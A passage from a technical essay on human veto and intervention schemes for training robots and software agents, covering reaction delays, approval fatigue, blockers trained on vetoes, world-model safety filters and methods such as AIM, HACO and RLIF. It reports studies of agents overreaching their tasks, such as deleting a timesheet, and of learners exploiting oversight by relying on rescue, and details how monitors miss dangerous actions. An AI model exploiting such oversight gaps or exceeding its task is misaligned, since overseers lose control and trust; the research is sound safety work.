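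Software can predict some of an action's consequences for the teacher, as in the driving experiments where Cai and colleagues displayed the car's predicted path. The display that spelled out the combined effect had the same purpose, and participants who used it approved 22 of the 80 hidden violations. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with either display. The software must also detect the danger. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have had no warning of the rest.

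### Reacting in time

The overseers in *Trial without Error* took 0.8 seconds on average to process one observation in Pong, even though the researchers had slowed the game down for them. With that delay, a teacher who can only react to movement responds after an arm moving at 20 cm per second has travelled about 16 cm, or a car at 50 km/h about 11 metres.

A veto closes this gap by making the robot wait, which slows it down. If the arm moves 5 cm at a time, each move takes a quarter of a second, so a two-second review window before every move makes the motion take nine times as long. The robot could announce its next action while still carrying out the current one, as Nexi did. But to give the teacher the same two seconds, a car at 50 km/h would have to announce each action 28 metres ahead, and the traffic might change before it got there.

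Waiting must also be safe, but it isn't in the emergency-braking example from Senft and colleagues. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when it detects an obstacle 20 metres ahead, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second.

| What the car does | Result |
|---|---|
| Brakes fully at once | Stops 7.9 m before the obstacle |
| Waits 0.8 seconds for approval, then brakes fully | Hits it at 26 km/h |
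| Waits three seconds for approval | Hits it at 50 km/h, before the window closes |
| Brakes gently for 0.8 seconds while it waits, then fully | Stops 1.6 m before the obstacle |

The car can wait at most 0.57 seconds and still stop in time. While it waits, it keeps driving, which is also an action nobody has reviewed. A review window protects people only if what the robot does while waiting is safer than the action under review.

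Gentle braking (here 3 m/s²) makes the wait safer and gives the drivers behind some warning, but it helps only over a narrow range of distances. Alternatively, the teacher can approve a rule in advance, such as full braking for any obstacle within 25 metres. The car then acts in time, but the teacher can't veto the braking if the obstacle turns out to be a plastic bag.

When a teacher takes over a moving robot, the teacher's delay in reacting also makes the training data worse. In *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2019) describe an expert who reacts to the danger of an action several steps after the robot took it. In one sequence from their driving simulator, the car has already left its lane in the first image, but the expert doesn't intervene until the fourth. The learner gets examples of how to return to the lane, but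 no corrections for the actions that caused the drift.

Their remedy, *backtracking*, stores the last M steps. When the expert intervenes, the algorithm treats the action M steps ago as correct and replaces the later ones with a gradual change from that action to the expert's. Suppose M is 4, the wheel was straight (0) four steps ago, and the expert now steers to −0.8, where −1 is fully left. With even spacing, the three actions in between become −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The simulator recorded four frames a second, so the learner is trained to begin the turn three quarters of a second earlier, which is about 10 metres at 50 km/h.

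Bi and colleagues also split the policy into one part that predicts where the car should be a few frames later and another that chooses an action to get there. Even a late correction brings the car back into its lane, so its position a second or so later depends little on the delay. Predicting five frames ahead worked best. With both changes, the car drove longer and farther between interventions than with the older methods.

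The actions that backtracking rewrites are guesses, because nobody confirms them. The method also requires actions that can be interpolated, so it doesn't work for words such as "in" and "ahead", which have no midpoint. The expert in the simulator was partly a steering program, so the experiment doesn't show how late people react.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that a learner gains less overall from late corrections, even though they show it how to recover from trouble. They trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of data from a scripted expert who intervened after a short, medium or long delay. The average reward was 4,165 with the short delay, 3,714 with the medium delay and 3,343 with the long delay. When people supervised a simulated car, they sometimes intervened late, either because they were slow or because they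 had waited to see whether the car would recover. Sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash.

### Staying attentive

SPARC counts a proposal that the teacher missed as approved. Take the classroom robot's rewards, 1 for an accepted proposal and −1 for a refused one. If the teacher catches a share q of the occasions on which the robot proposes some bad action, the stored rewards for that action average

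(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

This is positive whenever the teacher catches fewer than half. The classroom robot used the closest stored example instead of an average, so a single miss could make the robot repeat the action in a similar situation, and the teacher would then have to catch it again.

Recent tests with software agents give an idea of how large q is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax reports a more direct test, in which people reviewed commands known to be dangerous and stopped 143 of 1,053. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If the classroom robot kept up the pace of its logged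 minute, a teacher would reach fifty proposals in about six minutes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this gradual loss of attention *approval fatigue*. Anthropic was arguing for letting software approve most commands, so it had an interest in the result, but other research has found something similar. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

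Teachers can also let unwanted actions through when they are not tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without a software background approve or refuse each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. A session took about eleven minutes, so few participants can have been tired. Some of the extra actions may have seemed helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. But 35% also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

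The table applies the formula to these catch rates, as if a learner had averaged the rewards.

| Test | Unwanted actions caught | Average reward for an unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands in the Claude Code test | 13.6% | +0.73 |
| Unsafe actions with a short description | 45.0% | +0.10 |
| Actions beyond the task in the simulated day | 59.6% | −0.19 |
| Unsafe actions with the combined effect spelled out | 75.8% | −0.52 |

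In the first two cases, the learner would come to prefer the actions that its teacher was supposed to prevent.

Yan found no sign that people look more carefully when they are asked less often. Another group of participants set rules in advance and then saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which actions they saw. Both groups nevertheless reported a high degree of control, so a teacher's feeling of control is poor evidence that the veto works.

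People who use a coding agent want to get on with their work, and each refusal delays them. A therapist watching a child has more reason to refuse, and the classroom teacher did err toward refusing when she cancelled good suggestions. This difference in incentives is probably the best argument against applying the figures for software directly to robots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval, rotating people between tasks, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

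Under passive approval, however, review time can't be measured when the teacher stays silent. A designer could instead insert an occasional wrong proposal that the robot would never carry out, and count how many the teacher stops. Errors in the record can also be corrected later. In *Trial without Error*, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the data from one game and retrained the model. The game character's death rate then fell by a factor of twenty.

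### Having a better action ready

The proof assumes that a replacement action comes from the teacher's usual policy. In *Q-OIL*, many corrections were no better than the robot's own action, and people chose worse actions when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the task. The study divided the number of steps to the goal after a given action by the number after the best possible action. This ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. People made slower progress than an expert in 83% of the periods when they were in control, and moved further from the goal in 30.1%.

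Suppose γ is 0.99, the teacher vetoes a fifth of all actions, and the replacements are on average 0.05 worse than the teacher's usual action. The guaranteed return then falls by a further 0.2 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.

The difficulty of steering the arm by hand may explain much of the poor result in *Q-OIL*, but easier controls would not remove every problem. The study also found that people and robots sometimes approached a task differently, such as by grasping an object from the left or from the right. If a teacher replaces a single action to start a grasp from the left, the robot may return to its own approach at the next step.

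People also disagree about which actions need replacing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a study in which reviewers labeled 125 software-agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Rotating teachers to keep them fresh would therefore train the robot on a mixture of standards.

### When people step in, and what their silence means

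A robot that treats silence as approval assumes that the teacher would have objected to a bad action. *Q-OIL* suggests that people respond instead to a recent lack of progress. Over 24 training runs, the robot's action just before a takeover was about as good, on average, as its actions at other times, but the robot had recently made little progress or had lost ground.

In held-out data, a model based on recent progress identified 61% of the takeovers, while a model based on the quality of the current action identified 45%. Both raised many false alarms, and only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the progress model were real takeovers. The researchers had told participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain why recent progress predicted takeovers better.

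If people do wait for progress to stall before interrupting, they stay silent during the actions that cause the stall and then interrupt one that may be good. A learner that treats silence as approval and interruption as disapproval will reinforce the actions that caused the stall and may penalize a good one.

Korkmaz and Bıyık model the decision differently. In MILE, a teacher compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and steps in if the difference is worth the effort. The probability of an intervention is

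Φ(Q(s, a_T) − E[Q(s, a)] − c)

Here a_T is the action the teacher would take, and Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s. E averages over the actions the teacher expects from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ turns the result into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5.

Suppose the cup is in the edge lane with two steps left, and c is 3. A teacher who expects the robot to move out one time in twenty puts the robot's average at 2.7, compared with 8.1 for "in". The probability of intervening is Φ(8.1 − 2.7 − 3), or about 99%. If the robot has improved and the teacher expects "out" only one time in a hundred, the average rises to 7.0 and the probability falls to about 3%. This teacher will almost certainly stay silent even when the robot is about to move out, because the decision to intervene depends on how the teacher expects the robot to behave, not on the action it is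 about to take.

The learner does not know the teacher's policy or expectations, so MILE trains a neural network to model each. Together, the networks predict when the teacher will intervene and what the teacher will do. MILE then treats a step without intervention as evidence that the expected gain from intervening was small, which is weaker than approval of the particular action.

Ten people tested this on a real robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole. MILE predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no intervention. The simulated experiments are less informative about people, because the simulated teachers followed MILE's own formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the formula ignores the recent past, which seemed to matter most in *Q-OIL*, and that it assumes teachers have an accurate idea of what the robot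 will do.

In both studies, people had to act without seeing the robot's next action. If the teacher does see it, the value of that action replaces the average in MILE's formula. A teacher who is looking will then veto "Out" almost every time, however good the robot's record. The teacher will still tend to allow any action that loses less than c, so c replaces ε in the proof. An interface that makes vetoing easier lowers c, which strengthens the guarantee and reduces the teacher's work.

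Zhu and colleagues show that a learner can do badly when it too readily treats a teacher's silence as approval. They tested a method that treats states as good if no intervention follows within 30 steps. On a simulated highway with delayed interventions, all of its test drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for a method that learned only from the expert's actions. At a roundabout, however, the first method had somewhat fewer such failures than the second.

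Their own method asks supervisors to rate how late each intervention came, on a scale from 1 to 4. It counts a stretch without an intervention as better than one that led to an intervention only if the supervisor was at least as strict during the stretch without one. On the highway, 34% of its test drives ended early, compared with 50% when it did not also learn from additional unsupervised drives. A robot with a veto interface could apply a similar rule if it recorded whether the teacher was looking at the screen during each stretch without a veto.

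## Training a model to take over the veto

Some learning programs need far more practice than anyone can watch. The game-playing agents of 2017 could take 100 million frames to explore a difficult Atari game. The overseer in *Trial without Error*, by Saunders and colleagues, averaged 0.8 seconds a frame on Pong. At that pace, reviewing 100 million frames would take one person two and a half years without a break. Saunders and colleagues instead had a person veto actions for the first 4.5 hours of training, then trained a *blocker*, a model that imitates the overseer's decisions about which actions to veto.

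### How recorded vetoes train a blocker

Each review produces a labelled example consisting of the state, the proposed action, and whether the overseer blocked it. In the cup task, "out" from the edge lane would be labelled "blocked", and "in" would be labelled "passed". A small neural network, the blocker, takes the screen image and the action as input and learns to predict the label. Once it does well on examples held back from training, it replaces the overseer and reviews every later proposal.

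Unlike a SPARC teacher, the overseers blocked only catastrophic actions, which they defined as unacceptable under any circumstances, and allowed clumsy ones. A blocker trained on their decisions doesn't help a learner play well, but it can guard a different learner from the one that produced its training data.

The network gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the blocker vetoes any action that scores above a threshold. Suppose "out" scores 0.9 from the edge lane and 0.3 from the inner lane, while "ahead" in the inner lane scores 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 stops only the fall. A threshold of 0.1 also keeps the cup out of the edge lane, which does little harm. A threshold of 0.01 blocks "ahead" as well, so the cup can no longer advance to the tray. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless veto, Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising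 it until the agent can learn its task.

The agent also receives a penalty for each blocked proposal, in place of the reward for that step. Without the penalty, it has little reason to stop proposing the blocked action. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) removed the penalty in a simulated navigation task. Their agent could then learn about the danger only when the blocker failed, and it never settled on the best policy.

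In principle, the blocker should also learn which action the overseer would substitute. Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules in their experiments, where either the overseer named a fixed safe action in advance or the agent had to choose again from the remaining actions. Neither rule draws the replacement from the teacher's usual policy, so the earlier guarantee on returns doesn't apply.

### Three Atari games

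An Atari character's death does no real harm, so the researchers designated certain game outcomes as catastrophic. They chose only locally avoidable outcomes, meaning ones that a change of action at the last moment can still prevent.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with a blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
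| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Two of the researchers acted as overseers while the games ran slowly. The blocker then took over, and the games ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocked agents still learned to play well.

In Road Runner, the blocker reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, which would still be a poor record for a machine that can hurt someone. The catastrophes in this game were more varied than in the other two, and the training data did not cover them all.

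The Pong blocker also worked for learners it had not been trained on, including one that used a different learning algorithm. It stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had previously earned rewards for going there. This is good evidence that a blocker can be reused, though only for about the simplest possible danger.

### Punishing an action without blocking it

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large enough penalty could eventually make blocking unnecessary. Their agents received the penalty for a catastrophic action but were free to carry it out once the human overseer had left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never produce a net gain. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them.

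To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent still proposed to enter the zone while a blocker prevented it. They varied whether the agent kept learning or had its policy frozen by setting the learning rate to zero, and whether it sampled actions from the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one. The table gives catastrophic proposals per episode.

| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning rate zero |
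|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

The ordinary agent, in the top left cell, proposed a catastrophe about once in a hundred episodes. Randomness explains only part of this, since removing it while the agent kept learning raised the rate. Freezing the policy lowered the rate in both rows, and brought it to zero in the row without randomness.

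Saunders and colleagues attribute the result to *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it has learned. Once the agent avoids the zone, its new experience contains almost nothing about the zone, and updates made for other reasons can undo what it learned about avoiding it. In the trained agent, the probability of a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. After forgetting, an unblocked agent has to enter the zone again to relearn that it is bad, while a blocked agent relearns this from the penalty for proposing to enter.

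A blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as such an agent keeps learning. Xu and colleagues reduced this forgetting by storing safe and unsafe experiences separately, so that dangerous cases stayed in the training data. The rates in the table come from one algorithm playing one game, and a different learner might forget more slowly.

### Mistakes in the labels

Training can push an agent toward situations that its blocker misjudges. In Road Runner, the first blocker kept deaths rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the agent was dying almost as often as one without oversight. So a blocker that passes its test when the human stops supervising may do much worse later.

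Part of the problem was mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames. Spending 20 minutes correcting them reduced the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Reviewing the log may take less time than any other safety measure in the experiment. It is also easier than live supervision, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide before a countdown ends.

### What rare catastrophes cost

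The overseer's working time depends on three numbers:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the overseer takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic proposals the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the overseer must judge for each of those examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the overseer's time.

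The ratio ρ was low because an agent new to Pong constantly heads for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, which made it safer to oversee but left far fewer examples for training the blocker, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that skilled, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

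Some of these figures reflect the agents of 2017, which started with no prior knowledge and learned from rewards over millions of frames. The blocker also had to learn to interpret images from scratch, with only a yes or no for each frame. Robots now often start from demonstrations and need less practice. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, each of which took 18,000 to 82,000 steps, or 29 to 131 minutes. One person can watch all of that training, but nobody can judge each step individually at ten steps a second.

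Rare examples remain a problem. If a competent robot proposes something catastrophic once in 100,000 steps, a run of 82,000 steps will probably contain one example or none. A blocker built on a pretrained vision model may need fewer examples, but even if it needs only 5 instead of 120, the formula gives 111 hours.

Researchers can also make the examples more common. Xu and colleagues sometimes started their simulated agents next to an obstacle, and they did not penalize collisions, so that the agents would not learn to keep away from obstacles. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and three to five hours of oversight were enough. Doing the same with a physical robot would mean deliberately sending it towards danger and relying on the overseer to catch every dangerous action.

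### Blockers that look ahead

A blocker that checks only the next action can't prevent harm that becomes unavoidable several steps before it happens. Later researchers therefore combined blockers with a *world model*, a learned program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used the world model mainly to speed up learning. Their agent had to cross small grids without stepping into fire or water. A planner tried random action sequences in the world model and executed the first action of the best one. The planner's successful runs then gave a second learner a head start. A person blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps before a blocker took over.

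| Catastrophes during training | Fire grid | Water grid |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error alone | 162 | 188 |
| Trial and error with a blocker | 54 | 157 |
| World model without a blocker | 49 | 100 |
| World model with a blocker | 7 | 22 |

In the water grid, an agent with only a world model did better than one with only a blocker. An agent that learns faster proposes fewer dangerous actions, so the blocker has fewer chances to fail.

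In Prakash and colleagues' results, blockers trained on data from the planner raised fewer false alarms than blockers trained on data from ordinary trial and error. About 83% of the actions they blocked were actually unsafe, compared with 63% for the trial-and-error blockers. Prakash and colleagues also claim that the planner-trained blockers caught a larger share of unsafe actions on average, but their figures don't support this. Over four sizes of training set, the planner-trained blockers caught 98% on average and the trial-and-error blockers caught 98.5%.

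The blocker for the water grid, trained on 1,000 steps of human data, caught every unsafe action in its test set, but the agent still fell into the water 22 times. The test set evidently did not cover everything the agent later did.

Xu and colleagues used the world model for the veto itself. Before each action, their system simulates several steps of the agent's current policy, and the blocker scores each step. If the highest score exceeds the threshold, a planner replaces the action. The system runs four copies of the world model and four of the blocker and averages the scores, so one bad prediction has less effect.

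Two versions of a simple task show the benefit of foresight. A puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. In the first version, the puck can stop within a single step, so a blocker without foresight works. In the second, the puck brakes so weakly that it needs about thirteen steps to stop from full speed, so a veto one step before the barrier comes too late. The system with foresight had almost no catastrophes in either version. In three harder tasks, with a simulated arm and a four-legged robot, it had fewer catastrophes than the other methods but did not eliminate them.

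This division of labour also helps the overseer, who only has to recognise the barrier, while the world model is used to predict which actions lead to it. On the wet table, a cup that enters the edge lane slides off two moves later. A person would label the fall, and the program would trace it back to the first "out", provided it simulated at least three moves and its world model included the water.

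If the world model is wrong, the blocker will be wrong too. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that an optimistic model may predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions and so delay the intervention. It proposes tracking the model's recent prediction errors and judging each action by the worst outcome consistent with errors of that size. This makes the system more cautious but can't restore information the model never stored. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains, a safe and an unsafe state can look identical in a model's compressed description of the scene, in which case the system must block both or allow both. In that paper's experiments, a separate network trained only to represent safety blocked the fewest safe actions.

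### Learning when to ask

A model can decide when the human needs to look, rather than replace the human. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces one such method, called AIM. The expert watches the first two runs and corrects the robot. AIM uses these data to train a function that scores how likely the expert would be to intervene against an action. The target score is −1 for the expert's action in a state and +1 for the robot's action if it differs too much from the expert's. A second part of the training passes high scores back to earlier steps, so that the robot can ask for help before it gets into trouble.

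The robot requests help when its proposed action's score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from the steps it controlled itself. The expert then keeps control until the robot's proposals are close to the expert's actions again. As the robot improves, fewer of its actions receive the target of +1, and the scores fall.

In a driving simulator, Cai and colleagues allowed every method 2,000 steps of the expert's time. Learners trained with AIM completed 82% of their test drives, close to the expert's 84%. Thrifty-DAgger, which calls for the expert's help in unfamiliar or risky states, reached 58%. Two methods in which the expert watches continuously reached 61% and 62%, because every step the expert watched counted toward the 2,000.

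The paper reports a 40% improvement over Thrifty-DAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In the driving test, both methods used about 2,000 steps of expert control, so the figure does not mean 40% fewer takeovers there, but AIM learned more from those steps. In a maze with doors, AIM used about 400 steps of expert control where Thrifty-DAgger used 2,000, and its learners still succeeded more often (63% against 42%).

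The expert in all these tests was a trained network that was always ready to take over. Cai and colleagues did not test real people, who need time to understand the situation if they have been doing something else. AIM also learns where the robot differs from the expert, which isn't the same as where it is in danger. For safety, low scores matter most, because those actions run without anyone seeing them. Saunders and colleagues had already concluded that a program that decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

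### Monitors for robots in 2026

Among recent robot systems that use recorded interventions, the one in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) is most similar to the Atari blocker. A classifier trained on human takeovers checks each proposed action, and if it predicts that a person would intervene, a second network adds a learned correction. The robot's policy keeps running while the person is in control, so the log pairs each human action with the action the policy proposed. *AutoIntervene* (2026) instead compares the camera view and the proposed actions with calibrated limits, and hands control to an operator when they fall outside those limits.

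In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), Yin, Zhang and colleagues trained a robot hand with 16 joints while an operator could take over by pressing a pedal. Their model predicts whether the operator will be in control at the next step, and training steers the policy away from actions that make this likely. By the end of training on the drawer-opening task, the operator was in control 1.8% of the time, compared with 11.3% without the model. The model discourages these actions but doesn't block them, so the Pong test result is a reason for caution here. The model also reflects the habits of the only operator it learned from, and Yin and colleagues warn that a more or less cautious operator might require recalibration.

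Other models take over when the robot stops making progress. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close the robot is to finishing and starts a recovery policy if the estimate stops rising. On five tasks, human control fell from 34.3% of steps to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. Its successor, by Lin and colleagues, reduced human control to 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a standard method. But automated helpers controlled about 56% of the steps, and one of them was a program written around the structure of each task. Success fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues removed that program. A person also remained available to override the robot in dangerous situations, and the 0.77% excludes time spent watching.

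A monitor can also learn from outcomes. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful and failed attempts, labeled only by their final result. It predicts the scene that a proposed series of actions will lead to and scores the risk of failure, which adds only 14 milliseconds. Like a human teacher, the predictor benefits from seeing an action before it happens. When Liu and colleagues retrained it without access to the proposed actions, its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance level.

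The full monitor scored about 0.80, both in simulation and on real robots. A monitor with that score could, for example, catch 80% of failures and interrupt 20% of successful attempts. On the real robots it only recorded its alarms, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the alarms had stopped the robot. Training on outcomes also requires failures to happen first, which is acceptable for a dropped cube but defeats the purpose of a veto when the harm is serious.

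Stopping the robot may not prevent a failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restored simulated robots to saved points in 66 failed attempts and let them try again from there. By a cautious estimate, only 14 attempts had any point from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding on its own. A simple scripted recovery raised this number to 34. In the remaining attempts, even a perfectly timed alarm would have helped only with a better replacement action than the robot had.

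False alarms quickly waste time if the only response is to stop and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would waste more time than it saved if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. The failures they studied were all attempts that ran out of time, and the calculation leaves out damage. Where a failure can injure someone, many more false alarms are worth accepting.

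### The blocker's missed cases

With a blocker in charge, the guarantee for the executed policy becomes much narrower. The blocker lets clumsy actions pass, so the robot may earn far less than the teacher would. What remains is a limit on accidents. For locally avoidable harm with a safe replacement, every accident is a dangerous proposal that the blocker let through. Over n steps, the expected number is

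n × b × μ

where b is the rate of dangerous proposals and μ is the share that the blocker misses. The product bμ plays the part of the miss rate m in the earlier bound. At Road Runner's final rate of 0.0001, a million frames contain 100 deaths.

Training the learner reduces b, the rate of catastrophic proposals, as the world model did in the grid tasks, but not necessarily to zero. The trained Pong agent still made about one catastrophic proposal per 100,000 frames. The number of accidents also depends on μ, the blocker's miss rate, which is hard to measure because dangerous examples are rare. Even if the blocker had caught all 120 catastrophic proposals from Pong in a test, that result would rule out only miss rates above about 2.5% at 95% confidence. At a 2.5% miss rate, the trained agent would still have about 25 accidents in 100 million frames.

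A blocker would have to catch about 30,000 dangerous proposals in a row to show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Even at the beginner's rate of one dangerous proposal per 166 observations, labelling enough observations to include that many would take 46 days. The calculation also assumes that later proposals resemble those in the test, which was not true in Road Runner.

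## What the learner can do without the teacher

Suppose the cup is in the inner lane with two steps left, and the robot moves it out to the edge lane. If a teacher is ready to bring it back, the expected return drops only from 9 to 7.29. Without the teacher, the return depends on what the learner does in the edge lane. If vetoes have always kept the cup out of that lane, the learner may be as likely to move it out as in, and the expected return of the same move is then about −41.

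The earlier bound on the executed policy also gives one for the learner alone. Once nobody is watching, every action the teacher would have vetoed goes ahead, so each veto turns into a missed veto. Let v be the average rate of such actions, L the most that one of them can lose, and ε the most that any other action can lose. The performance difference lemma then gives

J(π_L) ≥ J(π_T) − (ε + vL) / (1 − γ)

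v depends on the states that the learner reaches by itself, but the training log covers the states that the executed policy visited. The veto rate at the end of training is therefore not a reliable estimate of v.

### How far vetoes shift the states

Xue and colleagues bound the difference between these two sets of states. Their Theorem 3.2, in the symbols used here, is

‖d_E − d_L‖ ≤ βγD / (1 − γ)

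d_E(s) is the share of time that the executed policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and d_L(s) is the same for the learner alone. The left side adds up the differences over all states. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 2 if the policies have no state in common. D measures how much teacher and learner disagree about actions, also from 0 to 2, and β is the intervention rate weighted by that disagreement. (The weighted rate was a mistake in their bound on returns, but here it is correct, because βD is simply the average disagreement with zeros for the states where the learner keeps control.)

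With γ = 0.99, D = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the limit on the difference is 1.98, which rules out almost nothing. To keep the difference below 0.2, βD can be at most about 0.002.

In this theorem, the teacher takes over whole states. If the teacher vetoes single actions instead, the same proof gives a limit of 2γG / (1 − γ), where G is the average veto rate, because a veto moves probability from one action to another. If the teacher vetoes one action in a thousand, the limit is about 0.2, so the share of time the robot spends in any group of states can change by at most ten percentage points. At one veto in a hundred actions, the limit is again 1.98.

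The shift can be large even at that rate. Suppose that on an endless table the learner tries to leave the inner lane once in a hundred steps, and the teacher always replaces "out" with "ahead". The robot then never enters the edge lane, so the log contains corrections to 1% of its actions and no data from that lane. Without the teacher, if the learner doesn't know how to get back from the edge lane and keeps going straight ahead, it spends half of its discounted time there.

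A low veto rate is therefore a good sign only if the teacher is strict. If the teacher never intervenes, both sides of the inequality are zero, however badly the robot behaves. TS2C, which Xue and colleagues built on this analysis, subtracts a penalty from the learner's reward one step before each takeover, so that the learner learns to need fewer takeovers.

### HACO: learning from corrections without depending on them

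HACO, the driving method of Li and colleagues, has no reward from the environment at all. It builds a substitute value Q(s, a) from the person's corrections, using two rules. Whenever the person is in control, training raises Q for the person's action and lowers it for the action the learner proposed. At every step, training also moves Q for the executed action towards

γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π_L(a′ | s′)]

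where s′ is the next state and a′ an action the learner might choose there. This passes values back from corrected states to the actions that led to them. The term with the logarithm is an exploration bonus. An action with probability 0.5 earns 0.69α and one with probability 0.05 earns 3.0α, so the learner keeps its choices varied wherever the person allows it.

On their own, these rules can assign high values to driving towards trouble, which is a serious flaw. The person's corrections are the main source of high values, and the second rule passes those values back to whatever the car did just before it was corrected.

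HACO therefore charges the learner for causing an intervention. It treats each action as an arrow with two components, steering and pedal, and sets the cost at

C = 1 − cos(angle between the learner's action and the person's)

If the learner and the person both accelerate by 0.5, but the learner steers 0.5 to the left and the person 0.5 to the right, their actions, drawn as arrows, are at right angles and the cost is 1. Opposite actions have a cost of 2. This cost applies only at the first step of a takeover, and a separate value, Q_int, estimates the total of future costs. The policy then maximises Q plus the exploration bonus minus Q_int.

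Li and colleagues based the penalty on the angle between the learner's action and the person's because people react late. By the time the person takes over, the car may already be correcting itself, and a learner that proposes nearly the same action as the person should not be penalized. But light and hard braking point in the same direction, so a learner that brakes far too gently is not penalized either.

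After about 50 minutes of training, the learner drove alone through 50 scenes it had not seen before. The table includes HG-DAgger and IWR, two methods that imitate the person's actions during takeovers.

| Driver | Training steps | Successful drives | Safety violations per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 83% | 0.79 |
| Best trial-and-error method | 1,000,000 | 82% | 0.73 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 64% | 3.39 |
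| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 4% | 2.38 |
| Behavioural cloning | 36,000 | 1% | 1.00 |
| The human expert | – | 98% | 0.16 |

HACO matched trial-and-error learning with a thirtieth of the driving, but it had about five times as many violations per drive as the person who taught it. In a second simulator, it took 8,000 steps to match the success rate of a standard algorithm after 500,000 steps, though both succeeded only 35% of the time.

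Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method, with one training run for each variant.

| Variant | Successful drives alone | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 83% | Drove rather slowly and often gave way |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 40% | – |
| Fixed cost of 1 per intervention | 0% | Stayed where it started |
| No cost for interventions | 0% | Drove straight at the edge of the road |

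The car in the last row had learned to rely on the teacher to rescue it. The car with the fixed penalty ended up not moving at all, because some interventions came at the wrong moment and it was penalized for correct actions too. Single runs can't give precise success rates, but both failures were total and follow from how the variants work.

### Treating every intervention as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions as the only reward signal. The step before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on all the data, including the person's actions while in control, and learns to avoid interventions.

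People can often recognise a mistake without being able to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has shown that something was wrong, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake late. Penalising the car for the intervention instead teaches it to stay out of such situations.

In simulation, the experts were programs, some of which performed very poorly. The table shows results with the weakest expert on each task, scaled so that a good reference policy scores 100.

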